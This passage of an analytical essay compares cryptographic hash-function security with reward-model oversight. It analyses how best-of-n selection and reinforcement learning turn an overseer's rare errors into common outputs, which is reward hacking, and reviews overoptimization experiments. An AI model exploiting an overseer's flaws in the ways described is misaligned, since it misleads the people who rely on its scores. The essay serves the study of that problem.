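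SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision by brute force should take about 2^80 hashes. Wang and two colleagues announced a faster method in 2005, but no one published a collision until 2017, when Marc Stevens, Elie Bursztein and colleagues released two different PDF files with the same digest. Their search took the equivalent of about 2^63 SHA-1 computations, roughly 100,000 times less work than brute force.

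MD5 and SHA-1 did not change while people attacked them. The weaknesses in MD5 that Wang used in 2004 had been there since 1991, and years of attacks exposed them without adding new ones. Finding an input that produces a given MD5 digest is still infeasible, since the best published method takes about 2^123 steps, compared with 2^128 for brute force.

People who attack hash functions can gain publications, prizes and stolen money, but these rewards do not shape the protocol. In 2008 a team used MD5 collisions to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website, and certificate authorities responded by abandoning MD5. Builders who learn of a flaw in their system try to remove whatever depends on it, whereas training against an overseer strengthens whatever behavior exploits the overseer's flaws.

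### Attacks on shortened versions of SHA-256

SHA-256 mixes each block of input in 64 steps. Nobody has found a collision for the full function, so analysts measure progress on versions with fewer steps. Mendel and colleagues reached 31 steps in 2013, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the number did not rise for more than a decade. Going further required new ways for the differences between two inputs to cancel inside the function, and researchers had been constructing such cancellations by hand.

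Even the 31-step attack remained theoretical for most of that time. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports finding a collision in 1.2 hours with 64 processor threads. Progress then sped up. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) recounts that automated searches produced an actual collision for 36 steps in 2026 and a theoretical attack on 38 steps that takes about 2^104 operations, compared with 2^128 for brute force. The paper adds its own attack on 39 steps. Its attacks began as entries on HashSmash, a public board for reproducible attacks on shortened hash functions.

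That leaves 25 steps, which the paper calls "a substantial security margin". But the recent pace is a reason for some caution. After more than ten years with no new steps, eight came in about a year. An analyst in 2023 would have been wrong to treat 31 steps as a natural limit.

These collision attacks have little bearing on mining, which needs an input whose digest meets a target. Finding an input for a fully specified digest is closer to that task, but practical attacks that do this are much less advanced. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) covers fewer than a third of the steps. Theoretical attacks cover more steps but require almost as much computation as brute force.

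AI systems now take part in this work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, shortened from 10 rounds to 7. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the same model's failure to find anything stronger, let alone an attack on the full cipher, may matter more. AES and SHA-256 both have little mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, writes that such algorithms have "a high ratio of muddle to mathematics" and that few people expect a mathematical breakthrough against them.

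Cryptographic systems with more structure than hash functions have recently done worse. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the US government's advice that the likely target is not hash functions but 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites use to agree on keys and sign messages. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". A serious flaw in a fixed component can therefore go unnoticed for decades. If a component has survived attacks, that is evidence that an attacker's search is unguided and needs a known amount of computation, but new methods of attack can quickly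 overturn that evidence.

### A standard with a suspected back door

The definition is harder to apply when someone may have built in the flaw. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers for cryptography. Programs rely on its output looking random, much as they rely on the output of a hash function looking random.

The method uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s, its internal state. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the bits of the result. It then multiplies P by s to get its next state. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out what would follow if whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. From the output, that person could recover sQ after trying about 2^16 values for the missing bits. Multiplying by d gives

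d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which reveals the next state and so every later output. Anyone without d would have to solve a problem that cryptographers then expected to take about 2^128 steps.

The US National Security Agency had supplied the points, and nobody has published d. In 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents that Edward Snowden leaked, that the agency had written a back door into a NIST standard. NIST soon advised against using the method.

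Dual_EC_DRBG was a fixed algorithm. To outsiders, the search for a flaw seemed unguided, and they could estimate how much computation it would take. If the suspicion of a backdoor is right, the flaw was a reason for choosing the algorithm's points, and that estimate was too high by a factor of about 2^112 for the one party that knew d. So the requirement that flaws go unrewarded must cover the choice of a component as well as its later use. Cryptographers have since studied how to correct a hash function that its supplier has subverted.

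### Hash tables and chosen inputs

Most programs also use much simpler hash functions to find stored data quickly. A hash table puts each item in one of many buckets according to its hash, so a lookup has to search only one bucket. This is fast as long as the items are spread evenly across the buckets.

Java's standard hash for text starts at zero, and for each character multiplies the running total by 31 and adds the character's code. The strings "Aa" and "BB" both hash to 2,112. Swapping one for the other within a longer string doesn't change its hash, so sixteen such pairs in a row give 65,536 different strings with the same hash. In a table that searches each bucket item by item, storing them all takes about 2.1 billion comparisons instead of tens of thousands.

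Ordinary text almost never contains such strings, and programmers used functions like this one for decades without trouble. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described the attack in 2003. In 2011 Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde showed that a small web request full of colliding names could keep a server busy for minutes, and that many major programming languages were vulnerable.

The function was just as fixed as SHA-256, and it performed excellently on ordinary data. But collisions were trivial to find, and performance on ordinary inputs did not predict performance on inputs chosen by an attacker. Many languages now mix a secret random seed into the hash so that an attacker cannot work out in advance which strings will collide.

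### Reward models and overseers

A reward model is as fixed as a hash function once its developers stop training it. The search in best-of-n sampling is also unguided, but for a different reason. The reward model gives graded scores, so a near miss could be informative, but the policy draws each output without using the scores of the others.

Training against a reward model lacks the other two properties. Selection keeps the output with the highest score whether or not the output deserves it, and the odds of finding an overrated output are unknown. In mining, each attempt succeeds with a known probability, the target divided by 2^256. The chance that a draw contains something the reward model overrates may be one in a billion or one in ten, depending on what the policy tends to produce and on errors that nobody has listed. This helps to explain why SHA-256 can withstand 54.8 nats of selection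 while, in experiments with small reward models, true quality has begun to fall at less than ten nats.

Reinforcement learning also guides the search. If an output scores slightly higher by exploiting an error in the overseer's judgment, the update makes similar outputs more common, and some of those may exploit the error further. The overseer may also change, since developers often retrain reward models on new outputs and people change how they judge as they see more of them. Freezing the overseer removes only this last difference from a hash function.

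| Property | SHA-256 | MD5 | Frozen reward model under best-of-n | Overseer under reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if developers freeze it; people's judgement may still drift |
| Flaws unrewarded by the building process | Yes in most protocols; no in mining | Yes in most protocols | No: selection keeps outputs with mistakenly high scores | No: training makes such outputs more common |
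| Search unguided by near misses | Yes, as far as anyone knows, for all 64 steps | No for collisions | Yes, because the draws are independent | No: small gains in score direct the next update |
| Brute-force cost known in advance | Yes: about 2^128 hashes for a collision, 2^79 for a Bitcoin block | The 2^64 estimate for collisions proved far too high | No: it depends on how often the policy produces outputs that the model overrates | No: the rate also changes during training |

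## How selection concentrates an overseer's errors

Once someone has estimated how often a policy produces outputs that its overseer overrates, simple probability shows how far selection can multiply that frequency.

### Best-of-n and a rare error

Suppose a share e of the starting policy's outputs are wrong, yet the overseer scores them above every correct output. For example, if the policy invents a citation in one answer out of 100, and the overseer gives one invented citation in 100 its top score, then e is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1/10,000. This product is the flawed pattern's *exposure*, which is how often the policy produces the pattern multiplied by how often the overseer accepts it.

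Best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever at least one of the n draws is flawed. Each draw avoids the flaw with probability 1 − e, so

Pr[flawed output returned] = 1 − (1 − e)^n.

With e = 1/10,000, the probability of meeting the flaw is 1 per cent for n = 100, 9.5 per cent for n = 1,000 and 63 per cent for n = 10,000. It reaches 99.8 per cent for n = 60,000, the largest number of draws that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to test how true quality changes under selection. The flaw affects most selections once n reaches about 1/e. A developer who tries best-of-100 will probably see better outputs on average, because selection also finds good ones, and will meet the flaw in only about one selection in 100.

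To see how far this selection moves the policy, rank every output by the overseer's score and let u be its percentile, from 0 to 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected outputs:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

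because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. For n = 10,000 this is 8.2 nats.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Many percentiles can belong to the same output, and merging them can only reduce the divergence. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, for instance, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If the flaw in our example is a single output, the true divergence levels off at ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

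### Natural and induced error rates

Selection doesn't change the overseer's accuracy in this example. The overseer misjudges one in 10,000 of the outputs it scores, but those errors make up most of the outputs that users receive.

Irving drew a similar distinction for debate in a 2025 post for UK AISI. The natural distribution consists of the questions that people normally receive, and the induced distribution consists of the questions that reach them once the debaters have learned to play well. Even if people answer all but a small share of natural questions correctly, skilled debaters might steer nearly every debate towards questions that people get wrong. A low error rate on natural questions therefore does not make the debate safe.

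An overseer's *natural error rate* is how often it errs on ordinary outputs or on those of the starting policy. Its *induced error rate* is how often it errs on the outputs of a policy selected or trained against it. In the example, selection raises a natural rate of 0.01 per cent to an induced rate of 63 per cent. Only errors in the policy's favour become more common in this way. If the overseer underrates a good output, selection discards it, which wastes a good answer but does not show the user a bad one.

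Tests on ordinary outputs measure how often a flaw occurs before training selects for it. Someone who checks 1,000 of them has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing a flaw that occurs once in 10,000. Developers can instead test outputs from the trained policy, but they then need correct verdicts on those outputs, and they may have no better source of verdicts than the overseer. The result also applies only to that policy, since further training changes the outputs.

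### What a KL budget allows

Best-of-n is only one way of moving a policy. A more general bound covers any method that moves it by at most K nats. Sort all outputs into flawed and sound, and let p be the new policy's probability of a flawed one. Merging outputs into groups cannot increase the divergence, so

p ln(p/e) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − e)] ≤ K.

Expanding the logarithms gives

p ln(1/e) + [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + (1 − p) ln[1/(1 − e)] ≤ K.

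The bracket is never below −ln 2, and the last term on the left is never negative. Therefore

p ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/e).

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves this kind of bound and gives an example in which it is tight. *PACMAN* (2021) writes the same inequality in bits, where ln 2 becomes 1.

A budget of 10 nats can therefore raise the frequency of an error from one in a million outputs to at most 77 per cent. The exact inequality gives 76 per cent, so the simpler formula is a close approximation here.

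A small KL budget can still allow a rare error to become common. By the exact inequality, one nat is enough to raise an error's probability from one in a million to about 9.5 per cent. This is possible because KL divergence is an average, so a method can keep it low by leaving nine tenths of the outputs almost unchanged and changing the remaining tenth drastically. Best-of-6 also moves a policy by at most about one nat, but it can raise the same error only to six in a million, because best-of-n never makes any output more than n times as likely.

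*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) contrasts two limits of this kind. If no outcome becomes more than 2^k times as likely, an event of probability γ ends up with probability at most γ·2^k. If only the average change, measured by KL divergence, is limited to k bits, the bound is (k + 1)/log₂(1/γ), which is exponentially weaker. Other averages can be stricter than KL. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability, and limiting it to 1 would keep the probability of a one-in-a-million error to about one in 1,000. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) shows that, for sufficiently rare events, a family of such measures limits the increase far more tightly than KL does.

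For this reason, two different methods with equal KL divergences may not apply equal optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods, and note that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

### A one-in-a-million error and a 256-bit match

To always produce an event that had probability e under the starting policy, a policy must move at least ln(1/e) nats from that starting policy. This minimum is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million error and 177 nats (256 × ln 2) for an output whose digest matches a given 256-bit value. Bitcoin miners apply 54.8 nats of selection per block, which is enough to make the error almost certain but far too little to find a matching digest.

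This comparison is fair when draws are independent, because each extra nat multiplies the number of draws needed by about 2.7. A one-in-a-million flawed output takes about a million draws to find, while a 256-bit match takes about 10^77.

But KL divergence measures how far a policy ends up from its start, and finding that policy can be much harder or much easier than the distance suggests. The bound allows a policy only 10 nats from its start to produce the 256-bit match in up to 6 per cent of its outputs. Such a policy would have memorized a matching input. The hash function is secure because nobody can find that input, since a near miss gives no clue to it.

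Overseers often reward near misses. Suppose an exploit combines ten independent features, each present in one output out of 100. The full combination has a starting probability of 10^−20, or 46 nats, so best-of-n would need about 10^20 draws to find it. But if each feature raises the score a little on its own, and training makes a feature common once it has appeared and earned a reward, the policy can acquire the features one after another. Each takes roughly 100 draws, for a total of about 1,000.

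This case is idealized, but the two methods do differ. Gao and colleagues note that best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning modifies the policy that the previous step produced. Wahi (2026) makes the related point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that weight updates can make behaviour that was extremely unlikely at the start reachable in practice.

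Length also makes large divergences easier to reach. For a text, KL divergence adds up over the tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. An average shift of about 0.35 nats per token adds up to 177 nats over 500 tokens. Training can therefore find a flaw in an overseer even if the model was initially as unlikely to hit it as to match 256 bits by chance. Whether it does depends on whether outputs closer to the flaw get higher scores.

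### Why hard tasks are worse

Many overseers only accept or reject, as a set of software tests does. A developer can then draw outputs until one passes. Let q be the share of the starting policy's outputs that are right and accepted, and e the share that are wrong and accepted. Among accepted outputs, the share of errors is

e/(q + e).

The number of draws does not appear in this formula. Drawing more outputs raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing output is right. On hard tasks q is small, so most accepted outputs can be wrong even when the error rate is low. If e is 1 per cent, errors make up 3 per cent of accepted outputs when q is 30 per cent, and 91 per cent when q is 0.1 per cent.

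Real overseers often have a much larger e. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such verifiers, cites an AI judge that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. A stricter reward model it cites, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones. Researchers had made the wrong answers given to the reward model by corrupting correct ones. If these rates stayed the same at every level of difficulty, the formula would give the following results.

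| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Errors among answers the AI judge accepts | Errors among answers AceMath-7B-RM accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 29% | 3% |
| 5% | 88% | 38% |
| 1% | 98% | 77% |

The lower rows describe a common situation. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each problem in a set of mathematics problems and found that, for many of them, the model rarely produced a correct solution.

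Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming tasks. They drew at least 200 solutions per task from weaker and stronger models, kept those that passed the standard tests in the HumanEval benchmark, and ran them through a much larger set of hidden tests. Of the solutions they kept, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited retries, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison.

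When each wrong solution that passed carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation, because the tasks that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hard ones. If the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the reward for a right one, a weak model could do best by making no attempts.

The assumption of constant error rates does not always hold. *Checking the Checkers* found that general-purpose AI judges lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. Such a drop would make the lower rows worse. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that an AI verifier for software patches was more lenient on easy issues, which would reduce the effect.

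Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only with wrong answers that the judge accepts less than half the time. When a judge accepts a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a majority of nine verdicts accepts it 27 per cent of the time; at 60 per cent, the majority accepts it 73 per cent of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that using nine verdicts instead of one lowered the highest achievable accuracy on 61 per cent of MATH-500 tasks and left the average almost unchanged. On another set of tasks, it raised the highest achievable accuracy for 86 per cent.

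### Reusing one evaluator

Statisticians face a version of this problem whenever they use the same data to answer many questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began a general theory of it in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. In their setting, an analyst uses a random sample of n people to estimate averages for the whole population. The sample acts as a fixed evaluator, and each estimate contains some random error.

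If the analyst chooses k questions before looking at the data, the largest error grows only in proportion to √(ln k / n). If each question may depend on earlier answers, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n). With n = 10,000 people and k = 1,000 questions, these are 0.026 and 0.32, ignoring constant factors. The second figure applies to a badly chosen or hostile series of questions, and many analysts will have smaller errors.

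Smith gives an example that needs only one adaptive step. Each person's label is set by a coin toss, so no feature can predict it. The analyst measures how often each of k − 1 features matches the label in a sample of n people, keeps those that match more than 50 per cent of the time, and combines them by majority vote. On the same sample, the vote is right 55 per cent of the time if k is a tenth of n, and 67 per cent if k equals n. The excess over 50 per cent comes from adding up many small chance correlations, so on new people the vote is right only half the time.

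The same thing happens in machine learning competitions. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Kaggle, which scores repeated entries on one hidden test set and publishes the scores during the competition. It then ranks the final entries on a second, unused test set. Comparing the two sets of scores often shows that contestants had fitted their models to the first test set.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, showed that the answer an analyst reports is too high or too low by at most σ√(2I) on average, where σ is the scale of the random error in each answer and I is the mutual information between those errors and the analyst's choice of which answer to report. I is zero if the analyst chose in advance, and ln m if the analyst reports the highest of m equally good candidates. With m = 10,000, the bound is 4.3σ, and the actual average error is about 3.9σ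 if the errors follow a normal distribution.

This is best-of-n with an overseer whose errors are pure noise. Noise has less influence on the choice when one candidate is clearly better. In a simulation by Russo and Zou with 1,000 real effects among 100,000 false ones, choosing the highest results found mostly real effects when those were strong and mostly false positives when they were weak, much as wrong answers outnumber correct ones among those an overseer accepts on hard tasks.

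The independent draws of best-of-n resemble questions fixed in advance, while reinforcement learning resembles the adaptive analyst because it can add up many small mistakes by the overseer. Russo and Zou show that if the evaluator adds a suitable amount of random noise to each answer, the error grows more slowly, in proportion to k^(1/4)/√n, or 0.056 in the example above. Each answer is then less accurate but reveals less about the sample's peculiarities. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) adds that an extremely unlikely mistake remains unlikely on reused data if the analysis has revealed little information about the data, which is another use of the KL bound.

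However, the theory covers only some of the errors that matter for alignment. These are differences between a sample and the population, which a large enough new sample would expose. A reward model trained on a limited number of human comparisons has such errors, but it also has errors that its raters share. If most people prefer a confident answer to a correct one, new raters will repeat the mistake, and neither fresh data nor added noise will remove it.

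### When an error does no harm

Some errors have no effect on selection. If the overseer scores every output exactly 0.2 too high, it still ranks them in the same order as the true reward, so best-of-n picks the same output. Wahi uses this constant offset to show that an overseer can be wrong everywhere without causing overoptimization. The offset can also differ between prompts, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

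The harm from selection depends on which outputs the overseer misjudges. Wahi illustrates this with a policy that has five possible outputs, a to e, with probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 per cent. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so c is best, and the starting policy averages 0.31. One overseer overrates the rare outputs d and e. With this overseer, best-of-8 raises the average true reward to 0.68, but best-of-100 lowers it to 0.29, and with thousands of draws it approaches 0.10, the true reward of e.

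A second overseer ranks e last but gives the top score to output a, which is common and worthless. Selection with this overseer lowers the average true reward from the start, and best-of-5 removes nearly all of it, leaving 0.03. This moves the policy only 0.6 nats in KL divergence, while best-of-8 with the first overseer moves it 1.1 nats and more than doubles the average true reward.

Wahi concludes that distance from the starting policy is not enough to rank methods by vulnerability, and gives a counterexample with three outputs. The starting policy chooses each output a third of the time. All three are worthless, but the overseer gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. One method can only move to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, which is 0.28 nats from the starting policy and makes the overrated output less common. Another can only move to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which makes the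 overrated output more common even though it is only 0.013 nats away.

If one method can produce every policy that another can, and more, its worst case is at least as bad as the other's, although its search may never find that case.

The distance a policy moves still limits how much the average gap between proxy and true reward can change. Wahi shows that if the overseer's errors all lie within a range of width M, moving the policy by K nats of KL divergence changes this gap by at most M√(K/2). At 2 nats the bound equals M, the largest change possible for errors in that range, so it adds no information from there on. Best-of-20 sampling can already exceed 2 nats.

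## What happens to true quality when a reward model is optimized

Bounds like these limit how far true quality could fall under selection. Only experiments can show how far it does fall.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured this on a small scale. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, optimized several policies against it to different degrees, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, its scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

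### A larger model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made such measurements cheap enough to fit curves to them by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They defined this "gold" model's score as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They set aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against these proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

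The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R the gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The number a reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Both are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods.

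True quality peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so quality peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.25, quality would peak at a KL divergence of 4 nats and return to its starting level at 16. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b·d. The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

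Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy delayed and softened the decline without speeding up the early gains.

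Neither formula can hold at every distance. In the best-of-n formula, true quality falls without limit as d grows, but best-of-n sampling cannot return anything worse than the policy's worst output. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it applies there.

True quality also does not fall for every proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns under best-of-n: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. The curve can also turn more than once, contrary to the paper's theorem, which rules this out for any true reward. Suppose an overseer ranks outputs so that the bottom half are worthless, the next 40 per cent good, the next 9.9 per cent worthless and the top 0.1 per cent good. The selected output is good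 40 per cent of the time with one draw, 60 per cent with best-of-4, only 5 per cent with best-of-50, and almost always with best-of-10,000. A curve measured up to 10 nats is therefore weak evidence about what happens at 50.

### Policy size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not find the reward model's mistakes sooner. It started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes, both far smaller than current models, so capability may still matter.

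Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy near its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the start, but the gold score at any given distance was the same as without it, so developers could have had the same quality by stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which a developer who watched only the proxy would have mistaken for an improvement in quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

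### Methods without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarization, using policies of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

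Quality again rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. With loose limits on that movement, the best results came after a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the experiment does not favor either.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, the smallest policy overoptimized most. The two findings are probably compatible, because in DPO the policy is also the reward model. The amount by which it has raised an answer's probability acts as that answer's reward, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model.

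Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons determine about the policy. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B fits these data perfectly, but so does one that gives A and B the same tiny probability and puts nearly all the rest on an answer C that nobody has judged.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

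If the trouble comes from missing comparisons, training on more comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and that above that number, more data raised the gold score. Training on 8,000 distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. They did not find as clean a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of model size.

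Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The smaller of K and ln M sets the limit, so more optimization stops helping once K exceeds roughly ln M, and more data stops helping once ln M exceeds K.

The proof uses a simplified setting with many possible answers. Each answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of the answers is relevant. The developer sees the results of M comparisons, then chooses a policy within K nats of a starting policy that was chosen without information about the rewards.

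One half of the upper bound comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality says that for any quantity f, its average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is now the reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. Under the old policy R follows the normal distribution, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and

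gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why measured quality at first grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The other half comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, whose expected reward is μ. The most the developer can do is pick the best relevant answer among those compared, of which there are about 2pM. As in Russo and Zou's bound for the highest of several candidates, the gain depends on the logarithm of their number, and the same method as before gives

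gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close to this ceiling by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and produces a full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant answers and returns the highest-ranked one. Its gain grows with the smaller of K and ln(p√(2M)). The square root inside the logarithm halves it, so for large budgets the ceiling and the achieved gain differ by a factor of about √2. The same scaling holds if the comparisons have random errors, though the constants are worse.

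The table shows what this implies in the most generous case, where every compared answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1).

| Comparisons (M) | Nats at which the ceiling stops rising | Nats the all-pairs method can use | Ceiling on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| 1 billion | 21.4 | 10.7 | 6.5 |
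| 1 trillion | 28.3 | 14.2 | 7.5 |

Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats of useful optimization, so doubling the useful optimization requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. If only one answer in 100 is relevant to a given prompt, the 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons fall to 8.7. By the same formula, supporting the 54.8 nats of selection in a Bitcoin block would require about 3 × 10^23 comparisons.

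### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used a fixed language model to sample 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the answers to get up to 300,000 comparisons. After training proxies on different amounts of this data, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each (a KL divergence of about 8 nats) and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

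With error-free labels, √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks (R²). For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent for a formula based on √M and 57.1 per cent for one based on M. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, √(ln M) explained about 95 or 96 per cent. Replacing best-of-n with a calculation that approximates reinforcement learning under a KL penalty made little difference.

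These results are strong evidence that returns from data diminish quickly. They are weaker evidence for the square root, because plain ln M explained 99.0 per cent for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than the square root with noisy labels. ln M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves have nearly the same shape over that range. Statistical tests did favor the square root for the two larger proxies.

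The experiments also match the proof only loosely. In the proof, knowing the reward of one answer gives no information about the reward of another. Real reward models are useful because they generalize, and all the answers in the test were new to them. The budgets in the table are therefore estimates of scale, not safety limits. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the amount of optimization needed to reach it, so the advice to let K grow with ln M rests mainly on the theory.

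Another gap is that the theory does not predict a fall in true reward under heavy optimization. Its proxy scores each answer at the average true reward implied by the data, so the expected proxy score always equals the expected true reward. Optimizing this proxy too hard gains nothing but does no damage. Neural reward models have no such guarantee for answers unlike those in their training data.

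True quality does fall steeply in a related model. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does much worse than one that acts at random, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this and yields good outcomes. Both models imply that the safe amount of optimization depends on how much information about the true reward the designer has put into the proxy.

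### Accuracy before training and quality after it

Aouad and colleagues reweighted the outputs of a fixed policy without training a new one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories and used AI judges that pick the better of two stories. A frozen judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold standard. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

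The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained against the verdict-only judges reached higher quality in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge differently, so the reasoning itself may not have caused the difference in quality.

A judge's accuracy can be misleading, as one pair of runs shows. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60 to 83 per cent. The policy trained against the improved judge peaked at a rating of 803 on a chess-style scale, then fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against the original judge was at 542. The improved judge was useful only to a developer who knew when to stop training, because its lower natural error rate did not predict the decline.

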